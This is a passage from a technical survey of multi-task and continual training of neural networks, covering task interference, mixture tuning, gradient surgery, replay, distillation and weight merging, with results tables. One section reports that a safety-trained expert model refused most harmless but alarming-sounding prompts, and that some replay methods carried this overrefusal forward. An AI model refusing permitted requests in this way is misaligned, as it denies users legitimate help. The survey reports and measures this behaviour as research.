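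Experiments on computer vision isolate the effect of capacity fairly well. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) used five tasks that start from the same photograph: labeling objects, estimating depth, estimating which way surfaces face, and finding keypoints and edges. They trained a network on each of the 31 possible combinations until its validation loss stopped improving, so the number of steps wasn't a limit. In the smaller of their two architectures, one network for all five tasks had a total loss 19 percent worse than five separate networks of the same size. They then shrank the separate networks until the five together used as much computation as the shared one. The shared network was 0.34 percent better than these smaller networks, so most of its earlier deficit came from having a fifth of the separate networks'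 combined capacity.

The choice of partner task also mattered. Standley and colleagues compared each two-task network with two half-sized single-task networks. Estimating surface direction (which way surfaces face) improved every task that shared a network with it, by 1.4 to 12.3 percent. Its own results got worse with three of the four partners and did not change with the other. Depth and surface direction both concern three-dimensional shape, but pairing them lowered performance by 0.5 percent on average. The best pair was surface direction and edges, which gained 4 percent.

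With about 4 million parameters, pairing tasks reduced performance by 1.2 percent on average. With 16.5 million, it improved performance by 13.5 percent, though much of the gain was in edge detection. Different pairs worked best in the larger network, and the correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.08. With a twentieth of the training images, most tasks did worse in pairs. A developer therefore can't rely on how similar tasks seem, or on a trial with a much smaller model, to predict which tasks will help each other.

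Ramesh and Chaudhari (2021), in *Model Zoo*, give a theoretical reason why extra tasks can help up to a point and then hurt. They train a model on one chosen task together with others, added from most to least related, until there are k tasks with m examples each. They prove an upper limit on how far the model's error on the chosen task can exceed the lowest error that any model of its kind could reach. One part of this limit, the mismatch term, averages how badly the best model for each of the k tasks does on the chosen one, so it grows as less related tasks join. The other part comes from limited data and usually shrinks as the total number of examples, km, grows. A larger model reduces the mismatch but needs more data. The best k therefore depends on the model and can differ from task to task.

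They looked for this competition in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, treating each of its 20 groups of categories as a task. They trained networks jointly on more and more groups and tracked accuracy on a few of those groups. Accuracy on large man-made outdoor things was good with eleven tasks, fell sharply when the twelfth was added, recovered with the fourteenth and fell again with the seventeenth. Each result came from a separate training run, so some swings may be due to chance.

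These swings don't show in the average. A single network trained on all 20 tasks averaged 83.2 percent, against 80.7 for separate networks that each learned one task. The method the paper is named after did slightly better, at 84.3. Whenever a task arrives, it trains a new small network on that task and a few old ones, and the old tasks with the highest loss are the most likely to be chosen. It then averages the predictions of all the networks that have trained on a given task. The method adds capacity with each task, so the comparison with a single network of fixed size isn't equal. But averaging many networks doesn't explain the whole gain. On another benchmark, with one pass through the data, the method reached 81.1 percent, while an ensemble of 100 networks that never shared data between tasks reached 67.3.

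### Choosing the shares

Once the number of steps is fixed, the developer still has to choose how to divide them among the tasks. *Task Selection Policies for Multitask Learning* (Glover and Hokamp, 2019) states the problem as a budget of T steps and a policy that gives the probability of drawing each task at each step. The simplest policies draw every task with equal probability or in proportion to the size of its dataset. Adaptive policies set the probabilities based on what happens during training.

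One study compared four policies for dividing 200,000 training steps, of 16 examples each, among eight tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. The datasets ranged from 2,700 to 400,000 examples. Equal sampling gives each task 25,000 steps, about 150 passes through the smallest dataset and one through the largest. Size-proportional sampling gives every dataset about three passes, but the smallest task then gets only about 550 steps.

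One adaptive policy is a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which of several options works best. It draws a task more often if recent updates have lowered that task's loss. The other uses the log of a run with equal sampling to estimate which fixed shares of the steps would have earned more reward. A step earns reward only if the task's loss has fallen since the previous draw, and the reward is larger when the loss is still high. An extra term keeps the policy from giving nearly all the steps to one task.

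| Policy | Average of eight tasks | Grammar (10,000 examples) | Entailment, small (2,700) | Entailment, large (393,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 79.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 82.9 |
| Proportional to size | 74.9 | 18.5 | 77.2 | 83.6 |
| Bandit | 78.9 | 49.2 | 74.5 | 83.6 |
| Learned fixed shares | 80.5 | 50.1 | 77.5 | 83.8 |

Size-proportional sampling ruined performance on the grammar task, which got only about 2,000 steps. The small entailment task did better with the roughly 550 steps it got under this policy than with 25,000. This was probably because of transfer from the large entailment task, which got about 79,000 steps and also tests whether one sentence follows from another. Training the small task for 25,000 steps may also have done harm, because it repeated the same 2,700 examples 150 times.

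The learned shares fell between equal and size-proportional. The large entailment task got 25.5 percent of the steps and the small one got 8.6 percent. The learned shares scored only 1.4 points higher than equal shares, and finding them took four training runs. On the benchmark's test set, the shared model scored 77.9, while separate models fine-tuned for each task scored 78.3. The shared model was 8 points better on the small entailment task but clearly worse on grammar and on rating sentence similarity.

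Equal shares are harder to defend in pretraining, where a developer may have dozens of datasets of very different value. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe in *Olmix* how they chose the mixture for Olmo 3. They assign shares to domains, which are groups of texts such as web pages on one topic, and one domain may help several tasks. They train many tiny models on different mixtures, fit a formula that predicts the benchmark loss from the shares, and solve for the best shares. They found that the number of tiny models needed grows in proportion to the number of domains, and recommend at least three per domain plus three more, which is at least 195 for 64 domains.

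The amount of data available for each task also limits its share of the steps. If code makes up 5 percent of the available text but 40 percent of the mixture, a run that processes as much text as the whole collection contains will use every code file eight times. Chen and colleagues therefore cap repetition, usually at four times.

Developers also keep changing the list of domains. To avoid searching for every share again each time, Chen and colleagues keep the old domains' proportions to one another and search only for the new domain's share. Suppose three domains have shares of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the search gives a new domain a share of 0.6. The old shares shrink to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, as in the formula (1 − q)·p_i.

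They tested this shortcut on a sequence of five changes that took the mixture from 24 domains to 64. Searching from scratch after every change required training 832 tiny models and improved the benchmark loss by 12.2 percent over size-proportional shares. Reusing the old proportions required 216 and improved it by 11.6 percent. The tiny models have 30 million parameters and are trained on 3 billion tokens, while the full model has a billion parameters and is trained on 100 billion tokens. If compute scales with parameters times tokens, training 832 tiny models takes about three quarters of the compute of one full run, and training 216 takes about a fifth.

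The shortcut is less accurate when old and new domains affect the same benchmarks. Adding code files to the mixture also changed the best share for web pages about software development. Recomputing that share along with the new ones, and rebalancing whole sources against each other, raised the improvement to 12.0 percent with 272 tiny models.

The best of these mixtures took about 20,000 steps to match the final result that size-proportional sampling reached in 61,000. That saving is far larger than the 25 percent more steps that a fifth task would require in the example above. But tuning the mixture gives this saving only once, so a developer who has already done it has less to gain.

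### Mixed and sequential reinforcement learning at matched steps

In post-training, tasks differ in their rewards as well as their data. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, trained two base models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on math and open-ended chat. The math reward depended on whether the answer was correct, and the chat reward came from another model trained to predict human preferences. The sequential runs made two passes through the prompts of one task and then two through those of the other. The mixed runs put both kinds of prompts in every batch, for the same total of about 480 steps. Each task had as many prompts as in a run on that task alone, which took about half the steps. Because the mixed runs were lengthened to cover both tasks, the arithmetic of shares predicts no loss.

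The table gives results for Qwen. The chat score averages three benchmarks, one of which runs from −100 to 100, so a low average doesn't mean the model can't chat at all.

| Training | Math | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Math only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Math, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat, then math | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Mixed batches | 58.9 | 38.0 |

Some of the loss is ordinary forgetting. Math training after chat lowered the chat score from 47.9 to 41.0. But the model that learned chat second, with no later training to make it forget, also scored 9.6 points lower on chat than the model trained on chat alone. The opposite order lowered the math score by only 0.9 points.

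Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Math training lowered entropy and chat training raised it. A model that starts chat training after math varies its answers less, so it finds fewer good ones to reinforce. They advise training first on the tasks that keep entropy high. Longer runs give this advice some support. Four passes of chat followed by two of math gave scores of 61.6 on math and 47.2 on chat, the best result of any sequential run. Two more passes of math lowered the chat score to 40.3.

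Order mattered even more with instruction following as a third stage. Training on chat, then math, then instructions ended at 59.9 on math and 31.5 on chat. Training on math, then chat, then instructions ended at 0.9 on math, probably because the model had stopped writing answers in a form the test could recognize. In related runs, math scores survived chat training only when the math reward had also required a strict answer format.

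Mixing both tasks in every batch avoids having to choose an order, but it did no better than training on the tasks one after the other in either order. Cai and colleagues also varied the share of math prompts from 10 to 90 percent, with chat prompts making up the rest. Math scores rose steadily with the share of math, but even at 90 percent the model scored below the one trained on math alone. Chat scores followed no simple pattern. The gradients of the two tasks often conflicted during these runs, which suggests that the tasks required competing updates.

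### Gradient surgery

Gradient surgery, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes the conflicting part of each task's gradient before the step. If g₁ · g₂ is negative, the method replaces g₁ with

g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) · g₂

and does the same for g₂ with the roles exchanged. Each corrected gradient is then perpendicular to the other task's original one. Take g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Their plain sum is (0, 1), which does nothing for task 1, because its inner product with g₁ is zero. Surgery turns the gradients into (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), which add up to (0.5, 1.5). The inner product with g₁ is now 0.5, and the one with g₂ is still 1, so task 1 makes progress and task 2 loses none.

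Cai and colleagues apply this separately to each module, such as the attention block or feed-forward block of one layer. The inner product for the whole model is the sum of those for its modules, so agreement in some modules can cancel out a conflict in others. A conflict in a few modules can also change the update everywhere, so they think whole-model surgery is too cautious. The extra computation takes about 163 seconds in a 30-hour run, but the method has to store a full gradient for every task.

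On Qwen, surgery by module raised the chat score of the mixed run from 38.0 to 50.6 and the math score from 58.9 to 60.0. The average over 11 benchmarks, including general knowledge and instruction following, rose from 40.4 to 44.9 on Qwen and by 4.3 points on Llama. Surgery on the whole model gave averages only 0.7 points lower on Qwen and 0.1 lower on Llama.

These averages depend heavily on one test. Qwen's score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers against those of a reference model, rose from 26.2 to 59.3, which accounts for about two thirds of its average gain. With instruction following as a third task, surgery by module gained 5.3 points on Llama but only 0.4 on Qwen, and whole-model surgery did worse than plain mixing on Qwen. The third task had already raised the chat score of Qwen's plain mixture from 38.0 to 49.3, so there was little left for surgery to improve.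 Either instruction training transfers well to chat or the chat score varies a lot from run to run.

### Damage without overall conflict

Conflict between whole gradients can't fully explain interference. Ding and colleagues measured the cosine between the math and question-answering gradients during joint training. It stayed close to zero, although individual modules showed steady conflict or agreement. In their sequential run, from code to math, question answering and creative writing, the math score still fell from 66.5 to 59.9 during training on question answering, and to 57.7 after creative writing. In the opposite order, with math after question answering, the question-answering score barely fell.

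They explain this by curvature, which caused all the damage in the first step of the two-weight example. They extend the argument from one small step to a whole training stage by averaging the curvature along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones. To test this, they looked for the parts of the network that both tasks use heavily and that question answering had moved against the math update. Resetting 9.8 percent of the candidate units to their values before question answering recovered 57 percent of the lost math accuracy without any training, and lowered the question-answering score by 0.13 points. At the end of the math stage, the curvature of the math loss in these directions was 4.5 to 7.4 times that in matched random ones. At the end of the question-answering stage it was negative, so one fixed valley doesn't describe the whole run.

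The same experiments compare joint training with sequential training. The step counts are for the checkpoints with the best validation scores, and the single-task row reports results for four separate models.

| Training | Steps | Math | Code | Questions | Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four single-task models | 1,950 in all | 66.8 | 52.7 | 63.3 | 86.2 | 67.3 |
| Joint | 1,035 | 64.8 | 48.6 | 62.1 | 87.0 | 65.6 |
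| Sequence | 1,215 | 57.7 | 50.5 | 62.3 | 86.5 | 64.3 |
| Sequence, then all four mixed | 1,365 | 63.5 | 51.1 | 62.6 | 86.1 | 65.8 |
| Sequence, then math again | 1,350 | 66.0 | 51.1 | 62.5 | 86.0 | 66.4 |

In the joint run each task had a quarter of every batch, the equivalent of about 259 steps. That is roughly half of what the math model used alone, 43 percent of what the code model used and 37 percent of what the question-answering model used. It is more than twice the writing model's 120 steps, and writing is the only task on which the joint model did better. The step counts are consistent with which task improved, but not with how much the others lost. Question answering lost only 1.2 points and code lost 4.1, although question answering had the smaller fraction of its usual steps. The joint run also continued until its validation scores stopped improving, so more steps probably wouldn't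 have closed the gap.

Ding and colleagues also tried CGPO, a method that computes a separate update for each task within a batch. It averaged 65.3, no better than plain mixing. The multi-task rows differ only slightly and each comes from a single run, so their order could change if the experiment were repeated. The 8-point recovery in math after 135 more steps is much too large to attribute to variation between runs. In a second model, from Microsoft's Phi family, training on question answering had lowered the math score by only 0.6 points, and 45 steps were enough to restore it.

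## Replay: spending some of the new task's steps on the old ones

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 135 more steps of math training at the end of a four-task sequence restored nearly all the math ability the model had lost during the later tasks. Replay spreads steps on the old tasks through the training on each new task, so performance on the old tasks never drops as far. The developer has to keep some material from the old tasks, and every replay step either lengthens the training or replaces a step on the new task.

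### What a replay step needs

A replay step trains on a batch of prompts from an old task. The target for each prompt can be a stored answer or one that the old model (from before the new training) wrote in advance. The old model can also score the answers that the model in training writes, as in on-policy distillation. Chen and colleagues found that a fixed set of answers caused more forgetting than freshly written ones, which is a reason to prefer scoring.

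In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Qiu, 2026), each replay step begins with the model in training writing four answers to each of 32 stored prompts from one old task. A frozen copy of the model from before the current stage then computes its own probabilities for the 16 most likely next tokens at every position, and the update moves the trained model's probabilities toward them. Steps on the new task work the same way, except that an expert model already trained for that task replaces the frozen copy, so a replay step takes about as much compute as a new-task step. The frozen copy may itself have forgotten part of the old task, in which case it cannot pass that part on.

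A developer can mix old and new prompts in every batch or insert replay steps between the steps on the new task. In the two-weight model from earlier, training on the new example alone ended at weights that don't fit the old one. Alternating between the two examples reaches the weights (0, 2), which fit both. Replaying the old example only every fourth step reaches the same weights almost as fast.

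Sparse replay can also work in larger networks. *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues, 2022) trained an image classifier on a task with five categories and returned to it after every few other tasks, which used images with scrambled pixels. Accuracy on the first task still collapsed between visits. But the accuracy that the network regained after one pass through the task's data rose from visit to visit, so the network was building up knowledge despite the collapses. The networks were still small, and the images were simple.

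### Penalties that need no old data

Some methods keep no old data and add a penalty to the loss of the new task instead. Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalizes changes to the parameters that matter most for the old tasks:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · the sum over all parameters i of F_i · (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here θ* is the set of parameters after the old training, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and F_i measures the importance of parameter i as the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's outputs on the old data. The developer computes F_i once, at the end of the old training, and can then delete the data.

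The method's main weakness is that it treats each parameter separately. In the two-weight example both weights are equally important, so F is 1 for each. Training then ends at (λ/(1 + λ), 1). The error is 1/(1 + λ) on the old example and λ/(1 + λ) on the new one, so the two errors always add up to 1, and a stronger penalty only moves error from the old task to the new one. The weights (0, 2) would solve both, but reaching them requires raising the second weight while lowering the first. The method penalizes each change separately, although together they do no harm.

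Learning without forgetting, a method by Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem, runs a frozen copy of the old model on the new task's inputs during training and adds a loss term that penalizes differences between the two models' outputs. Earlier evidence that forgetting follows outputs more closely than parameters supports this approach. But the method compares outputs only on new-task inputs. In the example, the old model predicts 1 for the input (1, 0), while the new target is 0. The penalty therefore conflicts with the new target, and training ends at the same weights as with elastic weight consolidation.

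Kar, Castellucci and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning of New Natural Language Tasks*, describe how this goes wrong with text. Suppose a model can tell whether two sentences are paraphrases, and the new task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. A question and its answer are almost never paraphrases, so if the old model labels these pairs, nearly every label is "not a paraphrase", and the new model learns to give that answer to everything. The problem is smaller in image recognition, where researchers first used the method, because the old and new pictures usually come from similar sources.

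Kar and colleagues wanted to add tasks to the kind of multi-task model that voice assistants use, when the original training data was no longer available. They copied the old model, added an output layer for the new task and trained the copy on two losses. One was the ordinary loss on labeled data for the new task. The other compared the copy with the frozen original on unlabeled text similar to what the old tasks handle, such as the requests users send to a running system. To add a third task, they repeated the procedure with the two-task model as the frozen original.

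They tested this on BERT, a language model from 2018, with text classification tasks from the GLUE benchmark. Without protection, accuracy on old tasks fell by up to 20 percent, and their method prevented this. Training only the new output layer couldn't damage the old tasks, but it left accuracy on a question-answering task about 20 points below that of a separate model. In the main experiments, the unlabeled text was a fifth of the original training data, reused at every stage, so they did keep old data, though not the labels. In a separate test, they used different text at each stage.

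### Two rules for the replay budget

As tasks accumulate, the developer has to decide how many replay steps each one gets. Qiu compares two rules. Suppose stage k of training teaches task k in n steps. With a shared budget, one replay step follows every m steps on the new task, whatever the number of old tasks. The stage has n/m replay steps, and each of the k − 1 old tasks gets

n / (m(k − 1))

of them. With 21 new-task steps per stage and m = 3, the first task gets all seven replay steps in the second stage. By the fifth stage four old tasks share the seven, and by the fifteenth each gets one step in every two stages.

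With a fixed share, every old task gets b replay steps in every stage. Stage k then has (k − 1)b replay steps, which over K stages adds up to

b · K(K − 1)/2

The table compares these rules with adding a recovery stage at the end. The developer saves a copy of the model after each task's stage and uses the copies as teachers in the recovery stage. For example, the copy saved after the math stage teaches math. The numbers are based on 21 new-task steps per stage, for a total of 105 with five tasks and 315 with fifteen.

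| Rule | Extra steps, 5 tasks | Extra steps, 15 tasks | Models to keep besides the new expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, m = 3 | 28 | 98 | The previous one |
| Fixed share, b = 3 | 30 | 315 | The previous one |
| Fixed share, b = 7 | 70 | 735 | The previous one |
| Recovery stage, 7 steps per task | 35 | 105 | One per stage |

With a fixed number of replay steps per old task, the total number of replay steps grows with the square of the number of tasks. With b = 7, the fifteenth stage has 98 replay steps and only 21 on the new task. If a developer can't make stages longer than 28 steps, seven per old task leaves none for the fifth task. Qiu suggests dividing a long sequence into groups of about five tasks and ending each group with a recovery stage, but hasn't tested this.

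### Five tasks in sequence

Qiu tested the rules on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, which learned logic, math, code, safety and instruction following in that order. For each task, others had trained a public expert model from the same starting model. The model took 20 steps on logic and 21 on each later task, and Qiu then tested it on 14 benchmarks. The comparison method, joint distillation, trains on all five tasks at once with all five experts available. The balanced average gives equal weight to refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

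| Training | Steps | All 14 benchmarks | 11 benchmarks without safety | Balanced average | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 35.72 | 34.86 | 38.43 | 22.69 |
| Sequence without replay | 104 | 42.87 | 43.84 | 45.84 | 36.34 |
| Shared budget | 132 | 46.66 | 46.12 | 48.51 | 36.29 |
| Fixed share, b = 3 | 138 | 48.12 | 47.13 | 47.64 | 35.76 |
| Fixed share, b = 7 | 174 | 48.95 | 47.76 | 47.53 | 35.10 |
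| No replay, then recovery | 139 | 48.64 | 47.29 | 46.89 | 35.39 |
| Joint distillation | 208 | 49.02 | 47.30 | 47.60 | 34.70 |

Without replay, the sequence ended 6.15 points below joint distillation on the 14 benchmarks. The shared budget closed 3.8 points of this gap, and a fixed share of seven steps closed nearly all of it. The way the steps are divided also matters. The run with b = 3 scored 1.45 points higher than the shared budget with only six more replay steps (34, because its second stage used seven, against 28). Under the shared budget, logic got 16 replay steps over the whole sequence and safety got one.

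Safety training did the most damage. Without replay, it lowered the average on the logic, math and code benchmarks from 49.10 to 39.52. The average recovered to 45.51 during instruction following, although that stage had no logic, math or code data. The models with a shared replay budget stayed between 48 and 49 after the safety stage.

Replay reduced performance on the newest task, instruction following. With b = 7, the score was 1.19 points lower than with the shared budget. The recovery stage also lowered it by about a point. In that stage, the teacher for the newest task is the model from before recovery, so training steps on that task can at best preserve its performance while steps on the other tasks pull the model away from it.

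A recovery stage of 35 steps did as well as 70 replay steps, but it requires the developer to store every intermediate model. Doubling the recovery stage to 70 steps didn't help. Recovery raised the average by 5.77 points after a sequence without replay and by 2.47 after one with a shared budget. It added only 0.28 after a fixed-share run that also aligned the models' internal states. All the sequences ended between 48.6 and 49.3 after recovery, so replay and recovery seem to repair the same damage. Some developers already use such a stage. Qiu cites GLM-5, a Chinese language model from 2026 whose post-training ends with distillation from the final model of every earlier stage. In a 2025 experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on company documents lowered its instruction-following score from 85 to 79, and distillation from the earlier model on unrelated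 prompts brought it back to 83.

Qiu also tried to make each replay step more effective by matching the old model's hidden states (its internal representations of the text) as well as its token probabilities. This added about one point under the shared budget and nothing with a fixed share. Matching attention patterns too increased the time for a replay step from about two minutes to about five without a further gain, and replaying more often took less time.

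### Refusals, answer formats and noise

The 14-benchmark average makes the methods that preserved the most look better than they are. The safety expert was overcautious and answered only 25 percent of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, while the starting model answered 89 percent. The models with a shared budget answered 71 to 83 percent, but those with a fixed share of seven or a recovery stage answered only 16 to 27 percent, because they had preserved the expert's overcaution along with its ability to refuse harmful requests. In the balanced average, the shared budget scores higher than every other trained method in the table. Replay preserves whatever the old model does, so a developer should check the old behavior before preserving it.

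Some of the apparent forgetting was only a change in how the model wrote its answers. After learning math, it began to put its final answers in a box. Two of the logic benchmarks score only boxed answers, and on one of them the score rose from 54.1 to 63.2. Most of that rise came from the change in format, because the model's earlier answers scored 61.2 when Qiu read them in the format it had used then. A third logic benchmark scores only a line that begins with "answer:", and its score fell from 46.7 to 35.6. By the end of the code stage, that benchmark showed a loss of 7.4 points without replay, but reading the answers from the box gave a gain of 2.0.

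The smaller differences in the table are also uncertain. Retesting the same model with different random samples changes its average, and differences of less than 0.46 points are within that noise. Results vary more between training runs. Qiu trained four of the methods twice, and the two runs differed by up to 0.75 points, so two methods trained once each would have to differ by about 1.5 points before the difference is convincing. The advantage of replay over no replay is well above that threshold, that of b = 3 over the shared budget is borderline, and that of b = 7 over b = 3 is too small. Over two runs each, the fixed share of seven and the recovery stage scored almost the same.

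Joint distillation with 104 steps, the same number as the sequence without replay, scored 48.68 on the 14 benchmarks. Doubling its steps added only 0.34. The sequence with a fixed replay share needed 174 steps to reach the same level, so learning the tasks one at a time took about two thirds more steps even when replay worked well.

### Merging the five experts

Qiu also combined the five experts by weight merging. The best merge scored 52.29, more than 3 points above every trained model. It used TIES, which keeps only the largest fifth of each expert's parameter changes from the starting model. Where the experts moved a parameter in opposite directions, TIES keeps the direction with the larger total change and averages the changes in that direction. A plain average of the five experts scored 45.07.

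This merge needs all five experts at the end. Another version merges each new expert into the previous result, so it needs only that result and the starting model. It had a high average score of 50.42, but a safety classifier judged only 19.6 percent of its answers to a set of harmful requests safe, compared with 91.1 percent for the fixed share of seven.

The experiment also favored merging. All the experts started from the same model, and training had changed their parameters by only 0.04 to 0.5 percent of the original size. Experts with different architectures can't be merged this way, while distillation needs only their token probabilities. Nvidia's logic expert was also unusually broad. It had already trained on math, code and instruction following, and it scored 48.90 by itself, about the same as the best replay model. On instruction following it scored 43.7, 9 points more than the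 dedicated expert. The developer could have used this expert instead of training through the sequence, and lost little except safety.

### Replay at equal compute

A method that prevents forgetting but doubles the computation is worth using only if it beats ordinary training for twice as long. In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) therefore compared methods with equal computation. Their image classifier had learned 1,000 categories from 1.2 million pictures. It then received another 1.2 million pictures of new categories in 20 portions, and trained for 400 steps of 1,500 pictures on each portion. All old pictures stayed available because storage is cheap. They estimated that storing one benchmark costs at most 6 cents a month, while one training run on it costs about 100 dollars. Computation was the limit, since 400 steps cover only a quarter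 to a half of the stored pictures.

Simple replay drew an equal number of pictures from each category seen so far. Prabhu and colleagues gave the other methods fewer steps to offset their extra computation. Distillation from the previous model got 267 steps instead of 400, and methods that search for the most useful old pictures got 200. None of them reliably beat simple replay. When the new pictures arrived in random order, simple replay had an average accuracy of 55.9 percent, compared with 54.9 for the best kind of distillation. When the new categories arrived in groups, the figures were 64.9 and 64.0. On a separate set of landmark photographs, with only 100 steps per portion, the gap was much larger, at 35.7 against 26.4.

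The gap on the landmark photographs also shrank as the budget grew, from 11.4 points at the end of the sequence with 40 steps per portion to 3.9 with 400. Elaborate methods fall furthest behind when steps are scarce, which is when a developer would most want them. This doesn't contradict Qiu's results. Prabhu and colleagues added distillation to replay that already had correct labels, while Qiu used the old model because the correct answers were no longer available. Qiu hasn't yet compared using the old model with replaying stored expert answers.

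Full retraining is the usual standard for comparison, but its budget grows with every update. Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023), in *TiC-CLIP*, worked with models that match pictures to captions, on web data from 2014 to 2022. If each update may use computation C, continuing from the last model costs TC over T updates. Retraining from scratch on all the data costs C for the first update, 2C for the second and tC for update t, which adds up to

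C · T(T + 1)/2

For their seven updates this is 28C instead of 7C. They used three sizes of this web data, and the table gives results for the middle one. The ImageNet column gives the final model's accuracy on that standard test of recognizing objects. The other columns give scores for finding the right caption, averaged over all seven models.

| Training | Computation | ImageNet | Captions from earlier years | Captions from the current year |
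|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 7C | 44.7 | 52.6 | 58.4 |
| New data plus an equal amount of old data | 7C | 47.7 | 60.9 | 58.2 |
| New data plus all old data | 7C | 48.9 | 62.1 | 57.3 |
| New data plus all old data, longer | about 10.5C | 53.0 | 63.0 | 57.8 |
| Retraining from scratch | 28C | 53.6 | 64.3 | 58.6 |

Replay recovered most of the loss on earlier years and lowered the score on the current year by about a point at most. With about 50 percent more computation, it nearly matched retraining that used 2.7 times more. On a smaller dataset, learning without forgetting used 20 percent more computation than plain training on the new data, but both scored 19.2 on ImageNet. Replaying all the old data scored 24.0.

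For language models, a fair test of replay replaces some of the new text with old text, so that the total amount of training stays the same. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) call this compute-equivalent replay in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*. If the new dataset has 100 billion tokens, 5 percent replay means training on 95 billion new tokens and 5 billion old ones. They first trained a 405-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of mostly English text, then on 200 billion tokens of German with different shares of replay.

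| Replay share | Loss on old text | Loss on German | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| 1 percent | 2.83 | 1.12 | 1.97 |
| 5 percent | 2.57 | 1.12 | 1.85 |
| 10 percent | 2.46 | 1.13 | 1.80 |
| 25 percent | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| 50 percent | 2.24 | 1.22 | 1.73 |
| Retraining on all 500 billion tokens | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

The first 1 percent of replay removed more than half of the excess loss on old text and raised the German loss by only 0.01. Further increases in replay helped less. At 25 percent, the average loss matched that of full retraining, with 200 billion tokens of new training instead of 500 billion.

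A model needs less replay when the new data resembles the old. When the new data was another English collection, replaying 5 percent old data was enough to reach an average loss of 2.37, compared with 2.35 for full retraining. The gap was the same for a 10-billion-parameter model, at 1.89 compared with 1.87. Ibrahim and colleagues also point to larger systems that used replay. DeepSeek's developers replayed 30 percent old data when they continued training DeepSeek-V2 on 6 trillion tokens to improve its programming.

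### A hundred and fourteen monthly updates

These comparisons involve at most 20 portions of data, and the language models were updated only once or twice. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, tested much longer sequences, using monthly snapshots of the web from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens from the first month and then on about 2.9 billion tokens for each of the next 113. One replay rule gave the current month half of these tokens and divided the rest equally among all earlier months, which is a version of the shared budget. Another divided them equally among all months so far.

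They compared both rules with the penalty methods and with retraining a model from scratch seven times, about every two years. The table gives the loss relative to a model trained once on all months together, so zero means equally good and lower is better.

| Training | Tokens in all | Earlier months | Current month |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Learning without forgetting | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 |
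| Elastic weight consolidation | 440 billion | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| Half new, half replay | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Equal share for every month | 440 billion | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| Retraining seven times | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | 0.037 |

The results confirm the earlier ones about penalties. Learning without forgetting made no measurable difference, and elastic weight consolidation lost about as much on new data as it saved on old data. Both also need extra memory and time, which the token counts don't include. Replay with a gradually falling learning rate matched the retrained models on earlier months and beat them on current ones, with 2.6 times less computation. Part of this advantage comes from seeing more data, since the continued model had seen 440 billion tokens by the end and the largest retrained model had seen 220 billion. When the continued model also had only 220 billion, half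 replay left a loss of 0.024 on earlier months.

Giving every month an equal share of the training had worked well in the seven updates that Garg and colleagues studied, but it failed here. By the last month, new text made up less than 1 percent of training, and the model fell behind on current data.

The shared replay budget worked well over 113 updates in this experiment, while in Qiu's it was already too small after five. In the last month of the web sequence, each earlier month got only about 0.4 percent of the tokens. But web pages from one month resemble those from the next, so the transfer t_ij is high and a step on one month's pages helps with many other months. Safety prompts do little to maintain math, so each of Qiu's old tasks depended more on its own replay steps. A developer can therefore share a replay budget more safely among similar tasks than among unrelated ones.

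Li and colleagues also found that replay can hurt when old data is out of date. They tested the models on documentation for two programming libraries. For NumPy, which dates from 1995, half replay lowered the relative loss on current versions from 0.070 to 0.038. For PyTorch, which was released in 2016 and is newer than much of the replayed text, half replay raised the loss from −0.002 to 0.032, and the equal-share rule raised it to 0.119. No method beat retraining on every test. On an average of 22 general benchmarks, retraining scored 50.6, half replay 50.1, and training on new data alone 49.6.

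## Training tasks separately and combining them into one set of weights

In joint retraining and replay, the tasks compete for training steps and their updates can conflict. Training a separate copy of the starting model on each task avoids both problems. Each copy gets as many steps as its task needs, and it doesn't matter how much it forgets about everything else. The hard part is combining these specialists into one model of the original size.

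### Task vectors

A task vector is the change that training on one task made to the parameters, or the specialist's weights minus the starting model's weights:

τ_k = θ_k − θ_base

Merging adds the task vectors back to the starting model:

θ_merged = θ_base + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + … + α_K·τ_K

Simple addition sets every coefficient α to 1. Setting each one to 1/K gives the average of the K specialists.

Models trained on different tasks often change the same parameter in opposite directions. Prateek Yadav and colleagues introduced TIES in 2023 to handle this, and Qiu used it in the five-task experiment. TIES keeps only the largest changes in each task vector, then uses the direction with the larger total change for each parameter.

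Suppose a model has three weights, all equal to 1. Math training changes them by (0.4, 0.3, −0.1) and code training by (0.1, −0.5, 0.4).

| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
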